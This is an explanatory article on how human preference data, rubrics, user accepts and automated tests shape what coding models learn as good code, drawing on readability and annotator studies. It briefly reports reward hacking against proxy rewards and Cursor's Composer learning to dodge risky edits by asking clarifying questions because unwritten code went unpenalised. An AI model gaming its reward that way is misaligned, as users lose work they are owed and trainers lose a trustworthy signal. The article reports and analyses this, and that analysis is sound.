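# Whose conception of good code coding models learn from human feedback

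## How human judgements of code become a training signal

Coding models are large language models that write and edit computer programs. Developers use them to finish lines as they type, write functions on request and, increasingly, work through whole tasks in a project's files. A model gets its basic ability by learning to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of prose and code. Later training, called post-training, turns that ability into behaviour that people want. Part of post-training relies on people's judgements about which of two programs is better, whether a program meets a written standard, or whether to keep a suggestion.

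Experienced engineers disagree about many of the questions these judgements involve, such as how heavily to comment code, whether a function should check its inputs or rely on the caller to pass valid ones, and how many tests a small change needs. Nobody has to settle these questions before training starts, but each judgement still favours one side, and the model learns from the judgements combined.

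Correctness, maintainability and the appearance of competence are separate properties of code. Correct code does what the person asked on all relevant inputs, including those no test covers. Maintainable code is easy and safe for other people to change later. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, separates correctness from maintainability along the lines of an international standard for software quality, and counts naming, structure, complexity and documentation under maintainability. Code can also look competent, with tidy names, long comments and a handler for every conceivable error, and still be wrong or hard to change. Training on human judgements therefore raises two questions: whose standards does the model learn, and does the training reward the appearance of good code over the substance?

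### From one judgement to a reward

Suppose a developer asks for a function that reads a settings file and returns the port number stored in it. The model writes two programs. Program A has twenty lines, with a comment above each step, a check that the port is a number, and an exception handler that returns a default port when the file is missing. Program B has three lines and stops with an error if anything is wrong. An annotator, someone a company pays or recruits to judge model outputs, reads both and picks A. This is one pairwise comparison, and a large collection of such records is called preference data. A different annotator might well have picked B, because a silent default can hide a missing file for months. In its simplest form, the record shows only which program the annotator picked, not why.

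The classic way to train a model on human picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a base model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons from annotators and use them to train a reward model that predicts human judgements. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a request and its answer. Finally, the coding model generates many answers to a set of requests, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the coding model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on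 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third.

The link between picks and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two programs, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives program A a score of 1.5 and program B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability that an annotator will pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual pick. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the gap between the scores widens a little. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the gap narrows by a larger amount. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predictions fit the picks about as well as the reward model allows.

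The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73 per cent. A statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that pairwise data can identify how much better one answer is than another, but never how good either is in absolute terms. This is awkward for code, because a judge who picks the less broken of two broken programs leaves the same kind of record as a judge choosing between two excellent ones. The formula also gives each program a single score, no matter how much the judges disagreed.

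Since the reward model sees no reasons, it has to work out from the pairs which features go with winning. If annotators mostly pick programs with many comments, comments will tend to raise the score, even if what the annotators actually liked was something else that careful programmers also do. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a coding model that trains against it for long enough will find the places where the two come apart. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

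average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large β holds the model close to where it began, and a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. The penalty limits how hard the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model. It does nothing to correct them.

Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in May 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the coding model directly on the pairs. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but defines a program's score as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the program's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. Fitting the formula to an annotator's choice of program A over program B then directly makes A more likely relative to B. The method is cheaper and has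 fewer components, which made it popular with groups that could not afford the full procedure. The standard for good code still comes from whoever made the picks.

### Other ways in for human standards

The judgements can also come from an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores outputs in a person's place. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a verdict from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is consistent but has systematic errors. One documented bias is that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. Human standards still reach the coding model indirectly, through the judge's earlier training and the instructions that somebody wrote for it.

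Those instructions often take the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria, frequently weighted, against which a person or an AI judge scores an output. Developers generally want a new rubric for each request, so they tend to have a language model write them; one recipe for science questions specifies 7 to 20 items per rubric. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls for positive criteria, which distinguish the better attempts at a task, and negative ones, which name critical flaws. The rubric writer must drop anything that applies equally to all the attempts, and must not reward a behaviour merely because most attempts share it. These rules reflect their drafters' opinions about how to judge code. The wording and weighting of the criteria also affect the final score considerably.

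Users also judge code, mostly without thinking of it that way. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the developer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company turns accepted and rejected suggestions directly into a reward, while most other providers use fixed datasets or paid labellers. Their simplified version gives +0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when it estimates that p is at least 0.25. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28 per cent higher.

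But an accept records only what a developer thought when pressing the key, so a plausible line with a subtle bug gets the same +0.75 reward as a sound one. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a later report on Cursor's agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also measure whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase (up 2.28 per cent in a live comparison) and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13 per cent). Persistence is closer to a measure of maintainability than acceptance is, but it is still a proxy. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

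The remaining route, test-based reward, appears to need no human judgement. The model receives a reward when its program passes automated tests. The wider technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert gives the example of a request for a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

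The solution in that example earns full marks, although it computes each number by calling itself twice, so fib(50) would take about forty billion calls. It also returns −3 for an input of −3 instead of raising an error. Whether either of these is a fault depends on what the function is for, but neither affects the reward, because the person who wrote the tests didn't check for them. Adding a defensive check, meaning code that guards against invalid inputs or failures, would not have increased the reward here.

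Test authors can also ask for too much. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, examines a well-known benchmark of repair tasks from real software projects. The company audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that reject functionally correct solutions. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Some tests enforced implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Developers had written the tests for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, to check one particular change rather than every possible solution. Both audits cover tests used to measure models, not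 train them, but training tasks built from the same kind of pull request probably have the same problem.

In some training sets, a model writes the tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by a group of universities and companies, describes ACECode-87K, a collection of about 87,000 problems. The curators had a small OpenAI model write 16 test cases for each problem, then filtered out the bad ones. The AceCoder project then compared programs by the share of tests they passed and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting pairs. Preference data can therefore be produced without any person or AI judging which program is better.

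### The balance in 2025 and 2026

Much of the training signal for code now comes from tests. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to software. They found that rewards from running the code are the most common, while rewards from learned preferences are growing fastest. They recommend basing the reward on execution wherever the code can run, and using learned preferences only for secondary goals and only once the tests pass.

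If test results and style are simply added together, a program that fails its tests can get a higher reward than one that passes. Suppose tests count for 0.4 of the reward and a style score for 0.6. A program that fails its tests but scores 0.9 on style gets 0.54, while one that passes but scores 0.2 on style gets 0.52. If the style score counts only after the tests pass, the failing program gets nothing. Posterior-GRPO, a training method from 2025, applies this rule to a preference signal that judges the model's reasoning. Yet Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are still common and that making one signal conditional on another is only beginning to appear.

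Leading companies publish few details of their training, so a count of research papers is an imperfect guide to what they do. What they and the makers of open models have published is consistent with the count. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, released a few months later, was trained mainly through a large-scale run on checkable problems, with preference reward models added near the end, alongside more of those problems, to refine the result. Jackson and colleagues call simulated coding environments the primary way of training models like Composer, with live user feedback as an addition. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent at launch, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It wanted the model to write code that "closely mirrors human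 style and PR preferences" (PR means pull request) and to run tests until they pass. OpenAI does not specify whose style or preferences it meant.

Preferences and rubrics cover the qualities that tests don't measure. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* assigns readability, clarity and idiomatic style (writing a language the way its experienced users tend to) to human preference modelling, because objective checks often fail to capture them. Most of the disputed questions about good code concern qualities like these. Two programs that differ only in their comments pass the same tests, so a test-based reward cannot teach a model how much to comment. The model has to learn that from its pretraining code, from worked examples, or from somebody's judgement of which version looked better.

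## What developers disagree about when they judge code

A function that returns the mean of a list is about as simple as a programming task gets, and there is still room to disagree about how to write it. Version A, in Python, does the arithmetic and nothing else:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

An empty list makes this version divide by zero, which stops the program with an error unless other code catches it. Version B checks its input first and catches the division error itself:

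```python
def mean(values):
    if not isinstance(values, list):
        raise TypeError("values must be a list")
    if not all(isinstance(v, (int, float)) for v in values):
        raise TypeError("values must contain only numbers")
    try:
        return sum(values) / len(values)
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0.0
```

The two versions return the same answer for an ordinary list of numbers. For an empty list, B returns 0.0, and whether that is sensible depends on where the list came from.

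### Failing early or guarding the input

Suppose the function sits deep inside a program that produces monthly sales reports, and other code has already ensured that no list is empty. An empty list at that point means something went wrong earlier. Version A stops immediately with an error that names the line, so a developer can trace the cause and no wrong figure gets into a report. Programmers call this failing early. B's type checks add little here, because Python already raises an error when a program tries to add up text. They also reject input that A handles correctly, such as a list of Decimal values, which financial programs use to avoid rounding errors.

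Now suppose the list holds customers' star ratings for a product in an online shop. A new product has no ratings, but its page should still load. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so the page can safely treat 0.0 as "no ratings yet". The data also comes from outside the program and may be malformed, and checking it on entry gives a clearer error message than letting it cause a failure later in the program. B is a reasonable choice here, while A would crash the new product's page.

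The same 0.0 does harm in a greenhouse. If the list holds the last hour's temperature readings and the sensor breaks, B returns zero degrees and the control program turns the heating full on. Zero is a plausible temperature, so nothing later in the program can detect the mistake. A would have raised an error, which the control program could handle as a missing reading. If nobody had written that handling, the program would stop, which is also bad for the plants, but at least somebody would notice. B looks more careful because it has checks and a handler, but it hides the fault.

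B also combines checking the input with making up an answer, 0.0, when the list is empty. A developer could keep the check but raise an error with a clear message instead. Python's statistics library does this, while NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, returns a special "not a number" value and issues a warning. An annotator who likes B's checks but sees only A and B has to accept the 0.0 too.

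### What test coverage counts

How much to test is contested too, and the usual yardstick is test coverage:

coverage = lines that run during the tests / all lines of code

Some teams instead count branches, the different ways an "if" can go. Version A has one line inside the function. A single test that mean([2, 4]) equals 3 runs that line, so line coverage is 100 per cent even though no test has tried an empty list. A second test, checking that an empty list raises an error, would be worth having but would not increase the coverage figure.

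The first test runs four of the eight lines inside version B's function, so coverage is 50 per cent. Adding a test that mean([]) equals 0.0 also runs the exception handler and the line below it, which raises coverage to six lines, or 75 per cent. This test is useful in the shop, where it records an agreed convention, but in the greenhouse it requires the wrong answer. A developer who later makes the function raise an error for an empty list will see the test fail, and may well conclude that the improvement broke something. If this test became part of a test-based reward, version A would fail it and the model would learn to return 0.0.

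### How far people agree about readability

Researchers have measured how much people's tastes in code agree by asking many of them to rate the same snippets, mostly for readability. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students at the University of Virginia to rate 100 Java snippets from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The snippets averaged under eight lines. Buse and Weimer left "readable" undefined because they wanted the students' own intuitions.

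Buse and Weimer measured agreement mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the snippets in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The typical student's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the group's average ratings. They concluded that people agree significantly about readable code, "but not to an overwhelming extent". They also trained a simple statistical model on surface features such as line length and the number of names per line. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings, higher than the typical student's.

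People tend to agree more with a group's average rating than with one another, because personal quirks cancel out in the average. A re-analysis of the same ratings, which appeared on the blog Shape of Code (2012) and in R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*, compares the students in pairs. The mean correlation between two students was about 0.2 in the first year, 0.33 in the second, and 0.37 in the third and fourth years together. These figures are consistent with Buse and Weimer's. If each rating is a shared opinion plus an independent personal part, a person's correlation with the average of a large group is roughly the square root of the correlation between two people, so a correlation of 0.3 between two people corresponds to about 0.55 with the average.

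A correlation of 0.33 is low for anyone who wants to collect pairwise comparisons. If the underlying opinions roughly follow a bell curve, two second-year students would put two random snippets in the same order about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Groups agreed much more closely than individuals. On Kendall's tau, a related measure, the combined ranking of the second-years had a correlation of 0.82 with that of the third- and fourth-years, and the first-years' ranking had correlations of 0.63 to 0.66 with the others. The students therefore share an opinion, but one student's ratings are a poor guide to it.

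Developers may judge code by different standards, but a fair amount of what looks like disagreement is probably people rating inconsistently. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, point to a four-line snippet from Buse and Weimer's set that some students rated 1 and others 5. They suggest that one group liked how short it was and the other disliked its poor indentation and uninformative names, which would be a real difference in standards. But they also drew 384 random pairs of snippets and, for each pair, looked for anything in the code that could explain why one student had rated the two differently. They accepted any visible reason, including reasons they disagreed with, and found none in about 32 per cent of the pairs. In a second set of Java ratings, by nine students, the figure was about 23 per cent. These percentages rest on the researchers'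 own judgements, and in the example they print, the student's two labels are only one step apart ("neutral" and "readable").

Vitale and colleagues had hoped to predict how readable each developer would find a piece of code. They calculated that a perfect predictor of the majority view would identify only 49 per cent of the snippets that an individual called unreadable in the first set, and 42 per cent in the second. They then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, three of a developer's own ratings as examples. It did worse overall than an older statistical model that had seen none of that person's ratings. Three examples may be too few, especially if one of the ratings was a mistake.

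### Finding code readable and understanding it

A reader can find code pleasant to read and still misunderstand it. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four lines that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. The lines are short and the names are sensible, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might raise an error, return nothing, or change something elsewhere. A developer needs to know this before deciding whether to add a defensive check.

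One study tested understanding directly with 63 people, most of them bachelor's students and 13 of them professional developers. Each person studied up to eight Java methods from a pool of 50, with access to the surrounding code and the web. When someone clicked "I understood the method", the software hid it and showed three questions about it. People claimed to understand the method in about 69 per cent of the 444 evaluations. Nearly three in ten of those claims, or about 20 per cent of all evaluations, were mistaken, meaning that the person got at most one question right.

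Scalabrino and colleagues compared these results with 121 metrics, which covered the code, its documentation and the reader's experience. None correlated more than weakly with claimed or tested understanding, and the largest correlations were around 0.16. When they combined metrics to predict whether a reader would get at least two questions right, the best model was wrong a third of the time. Understanding also varied slightly more between people who read the same method than between methods the same person read.

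Later studies have added little evidence that code metrics track how well people understand code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) reports that another team re-analysed Scalabrino and colleagues' data with different statistical methods and a focus on combined metrics, and found a small but significant correlation. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated a different experiment, using the same code but with bachelor's students in another country instead of master's students. It did not find the links between code metrics and understanding that the original experiment had suggested.

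This matters for training because properties that are easy to count, such as line length or the number of comments, can influence a rating without helping the reader much. An annotator who prefers version B of the mean function because it seems clear may not have worked out what it does with an empty list.

### Commenting, modularity, complexity and readability

An overall readability score doesn't reveal which habits people disagree about. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They built 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, they had CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, rewrite existing low-scoring code to score high, then reviewed the results by hand. The complexity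 and readability pairs came from public collections of human-written solutions.

The annotators were 73 people with a background in software engineering and a computer science degree, hired through a paid research platform. To qualify, each had to identify without a mistake which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, more modules or greater complexity. They could evidently see the differences, and in the main task they were also told what the difference was. They rated which program they would choose in their daily work on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Three annotators rated each pair.

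Mokhova and colleagues score disagreement on a pair as the average gap between two annotators' ratings. Their printed example is a function for Fibonacci numbers, with few comments in one version and many in the other. The three annotators gave it 5, 1 and 1. The gaps are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement is 8/3, or about 2.67. Averaging over all the pairs on each axis gives the following:

| Axis | What differs between the two programs | Mean gap between annotators |
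|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Share of lines that are comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Number of separate functions and modules for the program's length | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How time and memory use grow with the size of the input | 1.67 |
| Readability | A composite of features such as line length and number of loops | 1.49 |

If two people scored code by each rolling a fair die marked 0 to 5, their scores would differ by about 1.94 points on average. The real annotators' gap on commenting is almost exactly this.

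This doesn't show that annotators rated comments at random. If half of them always answered 0 and the other half always answered 4, two annotators picked at random would differ by 2.0 on average, even though each had a steady opinion. The comparison with a die also assumes that people use all six ratings equally often. If everyone tossed a coin to choose between 2 and 3, the average gap would be only 0.5, which would look like strong agreement. The lower figure for readability could therefore mean that annotators agreed more about which program was better, or just that they gave milder answers. Two people can also differ by 2 whether or not they prefer the same program, since ratings of 0 and 2 both favour A, while ratings of 2 and 4 favour different programs.

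Annotators who gave a middling answer sometimes explained it in writing, and their reasons were not always about the quality they had been asked to judge. One question about complexity paired a slow and a fast way to find the longest sequence that two strings share. One annotator praised the comments in the fast version and wrote that an algorithm commented like that was fine to use. Another complained that the same version lacked comments to explain its steps.

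Developers may disagree about comments partly because commenting habits depend on the project. Before collecting the ratings, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who generally agreed that company and project requirements influence the choice on all four axes. An annotator comparing two isolated programs has to imagine a project, and different annotators will imagine different ones.

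The content of comments matters as well as their number. Buse and Weimer found that comments by themselves affected their students' ratings less than blank lines did. Dorn's *A General Software Readability Model* describes a seven-line sample in which comments, mostly disabled code, make up 61 per cent of the characters. Two-thirds of raters called the sample unreadable, but Buse and Weimer's automatic readability measure gave it 94 per cent.

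Both versions of the Fibonacci function mishandle some inputs, and more comments would not fix this. Given a negative number, the function prints "Incorrect input" and returns nothing, so the rest of the program continues without an answer. Zero passes the check, which looks only for numbers below zero, and the function then prints the message twice and crashes. The heavily commented version labels this code as handling incorrect input. An annotator who is asked how much commenting they prefer has no way to object to these errors.

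### What models say they prefer and what they pick

Mokhova and colleagues put similar questions to 13 language models. They first asked each model which approach it preferred for a problem, for instance minimal or extensive commenting. In a separate session they showed it two programs, one written each way, and asked again. Random answers would match half the time. GPT-5-mini's choices matched in 25 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's in 35 per cent, so all three usually picked the kind of program they had rejected when it was described in words. The rates were no higher when both questions were asked in one conversation, at 21, 15 and 33 per cent.

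Some open models looked far more consistent, but only because they were choosing by position. Qwen3-8B matched in 90 per cent of cases, but it never kept the same option when the researchers swapped the order. The three commercial models kept the same option after a swap in 63, 35 and 55 per cent of cases respectively.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The test also measures what a model favours, so a model could fail it and still apply a commenting rule correctly when told to. The results are still a reason to check an AI judge's picks instead of relying on its description of good code.

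Five of the models also rated the pairs on the 0 to 5 scale. Qwen3-Coder-30B had an overall disagreement of 1.25 with the annotators, while the annotators had a disagreement of 1.74 with one another. These two figures are not comparable because they come from different formulas. Human disagreement is the gap between two people's ratings, while model disagreement is the gap between the model's rating and the average of the three annotators' ratings. A model can therefore score well by rating near the middle when the annotators are split. In the Fibonacci example, the human average is 2.33 and GPT-5-mini's rating is 3, so its disagreement is only 0.67, even though its rating is 2 points away from each annotator's.

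The overall spread of a model's ratings can be similarly misleading. GPT-5-mini's ratings were spread much like the annotators', while most other models' ratings clustered near the extremes. But GPT-5-mini's ratings of individual pairs were still among the furthest from the human average, at 1.85 overall and 2.31 on commenting.

### Whether experience, language or employer predicts taste

More experienced programmers seem to agree with each other slightly more. In Buse and Weimer's study, first-year students' ratings had an average correlation below 0.5 with their group's mean ratings, compared with roughly 0.6 for third- and fourth-year students. Graduate students did not follow this pattern, perhaps because their backgrounds were more varied.

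Working programmers do not agree much about which code is readable. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked 390 Java programmers to judge 120 snippets written by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. Each programmer judged seven on average. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. These numbers probably make the disagreement look worse than it was, because alpha tends to fall when nearly everything belongs in one category, and the majority called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, with no clear majority on the other 11.

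The team mainly wanted to know whether existing readability models could stand in for developers when training a language model. The best of the four they tested had a correlation of 0.325 with the majority's verdicts, and the other three were close to zero. One of those three, Dorn's, had reached 0.72 against the average ratings in Dorn's own survey. A formula that captures one group's taste in one collection of code may not predict what another group thinks of code that a model wrote.

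Dorn's survey offers the best evidence here on differences between programming languages. More than 5,000 people, from an online course and a programming forum, rated samples in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Long lines went with low ratings overall and in Java. The Python model did not include line length, and its best predictor was the number of names per line. Whitespace helped to predict the ratings of people with at least five years in industry, but not those of students with little or no industry experience. Dorn fitted a separate model to each group, and many of the features overlap, so some of these contrasts may come from the fitting procedure rather than from taste. The finding that no feature predicted ratings in every group is probably more reliable than any single contrast.

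A shared employer may matter more for agreement than similar years of experience. In a follow-up study, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) gave 30 of the snippets to ten Java developers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The developers' experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten, but they had worked on a shared codebase. Their agreement on readability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that matching a model to developers' taste may only be possible within one company or a group with similar views on coding practice.

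That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study had only ten participants, all from one firm, and no comparison group from other firms. The researchers also acknowledge that they changed the statistic and the design along with the participants. In addition, the statistic can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of all the raters. A value of 0.78 for the average of ten people would correspond to only about 0.26 for one person, which is no better than Buse and Weimer's students.

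### Defensive checks and tests

Mokhova and colleagues include neither defensive checks nor tests in their four axes, and they list maintainability and security among the preferences they left out. The readability studies don't cover defensive checks or tests either. Before their large survey, Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and drew 12 aspects of readable code from their answers, including naming, nesting, length and structure. How much the code explains itself is the only aspect where both extremes count as unreadable. None of the 12 is about handling errors or testing.

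The usual format of these studies would make such ratings hard to interpret anyway. Buse and Weimer used snippets of three statements because they wanted to remove context. That works for judging line length but works badly for a defensive check, whose value depends on what the calling code already guarantees, or for a test, whose value depends on what the other tests cover. Two annotators with the same standards could disagree about the mean function because one pictured the shop and the other the greenhouse.

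## Who labels the code

Companies that train coding models usually publish much less about their raters than the readability studies do, which makes it hard to tell whose taste a model has learned. In its 2025 statement about codex-1, OpenAI did not say whose style and preferences the model had learned to mirror. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's summary of an interview with the developers, is a little more specific, listing good pull request descriptions, matching code style, comprehensive tests and mergeable code among the "taste and preferences" of professional developers that the model had to learn. But professional developers disagree about how many tests a change needs, and an investor's summary is weak evidence of what OpenAI rewarded.

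### Contractors

Early annotators did not need to be programmers. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. OpenAI screened them partly on how they handled sensitive requests.

By 2024 Meta had people judging a model's work step by step as it ran code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes conversations in which the model could use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematics service. At each step the annotator chose between two candidate messages, or rewrote one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from there. Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate examples with very long inputs, because people read slowly. It mostly used examples that earlier Llama models had generated instead, including for tasks that involve reasoning over a whole code repository.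 The preference data for this stage still consisted of short examples.

NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of its annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents about 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, 8,857 of them about code. Scale AI recruited the code annotators and required work experience in software engineering. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

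About 25 per cent of the code annotators were in the United States, 20 per cent in India and 15 per cent in Egypt. For general questions, 57 per cent were in the United States and almost none were in Egypt. Pay may explain some of the difference. Scale AI sets it by project, skill and local cost of living, but Wang and colleagues give no rates. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare programs. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, or 7.7 an hour. Lambert estimates that human preference data of all kinds costs from about one dollar to sometimes more than ten dollars per judgement. At that speed, one dollar per judgement comes to less than eight dollars an hour and ten dollars to about 77, before the data company takes its share. Few American software engineers would work for the lower amount. Buyers may well pay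 more than a dollar for code, or the annotators may work much faster than Liu and colleagues' developers did. Otherwise the work will tend to go where wages are lower.

### What the contractors had to look for

NVIDIA took a side on one of the disputed questions by telling code annotators, in addition to its general guidelines, to check whether the code had sufficient comments and followed an established coding style, with a reference to Google's style guides. The general guidelines rank helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, with length and complexity of language last. Annotators who consider two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. The published guidelines don't mention defensive checks, tests or how easy the code would be to change. They allow web searches but include no instruction to run the code.

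The instruction about comments may have changed what annotators paid attention to. Wang and colleagues searched the written justifications for words associated with different qualities, and found words about length and detail in 38 per cent of those for code, compared with 31 per cent of those for general questions. They think the instruction probably caused the difference. They may be right, but the code answers were also about a fifth longer, which would give annotators more reason to mention length whatever their instructions.

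NVIDIA then removed much of the disagreement. Suppose five annotators give a pair scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that agree most, −2, −2 and −1, and records a win for the first answer. If even the three closest scores differ by more than 2, it drops the pair. The remaining code judgements agree very well, at 0.897 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but that figure excludes the discarded scores. If the two people who preferred the second answer had spent years maintaining a large project and the other three had not, the reward model would learn nothing from that experience.

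### Freelancers and volunteers

Researchers often hire people online. The 25 engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed about their four axes came from Upwork, and 88 per cent of them worked on company projects. The 73 people who then compared the programs came from Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 27 judged about 176 pairs each, and the other 46 judged about 89 each.

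Anyone who gets paid to write opinions about code has an incentive to let a language model do it. NVIDIA banned the use of language models, and its suppliers took measures to enforce the ban. Mokhova and colleagues compared written explanations with the output of popular models to catch people who had used them. If someone who used a model passes these checks, the dataset records the model's opinion as a person's.

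Comparison sites give voters free use of models instead of paying them. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe one that they advertised in open-source communities. Visitors ask for a program of their choice, try the versions written by two unnamed models, and vote. Many requests are for something visual, such as a website, a game or a diagram. Visitors can also vote separately on maintainability, though they have usually known the program for only a few minutes.

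### Developers who judge while they work

Users of coding tools provide far more judgements than any paid group. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues, although it often shows no suggestion. The company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step of training. If every suggestion counts equally, a developer who sees 2,000 suggestions a day has twenty times the influence of one who sees 100. Training would then shift the model towards the preferences of the people who use the tool most.

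Whether someone accepts a suggestion also depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports, from large-scale industrial data, that personal coding habits, project-specific preferences and properties of the code help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the strongest predictors were the developer's recent acceptance rate and history of suggestions. Typing rhythm also helped predict acceptance, and developers who often used the editor's help functions or automated fixes were less likely to accept suggestions.

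Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion with acceptance probability p receives p − 0.25 on average. Suppose two developers see the same suggested line of code. One accepts most suggestions and has a 60 per cent chance of accepting this one, while the other is in the middle of a thought and has a 10 per cent chance. The line receives an average reward of 0.35 when shown to the first developer and −0.15 when shown to the second. The model can learn to distinguish these situations if the surrounding code or recent edits reveal them. Otherwise, it learns an average over everyone's habits.

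Jackson and colleagues say that most feedback on Cursor's agent, Composer, arrives within an hour of an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They are also exploring versions tailored to organisations whose coding patterns differ from the norm. This fits the finding that colleagues at one company agreed quite well about readability, but it would also teach the model that company's bad habits.

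Alibaba's Qwen team learns from what engineers write to a coding assistant. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws on 125,528 records of work by a group of the company's senior engineers. A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each of the engineers' replies as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's previous step. It had to cite the words it relied on and choose neutral in unclear cases. "No, revert it" is negative, while accepting a result and immediately asking for something new counts as implicit approval. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the reactions were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and only 3.5 per cent positive, as engineers seldom praise code that works before moving on to the next job.

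Qwen-Plus also recorded whether each reaction was fair. If an engineer rejected work that had followed the instructions, the model could mark the rejection as unreasonable. Some of these rejections would be unreasonable, but in other cases the engineer might have been enforcing an unwritten project convention. An outside judge, human or AI, would have trouble telling the difference.

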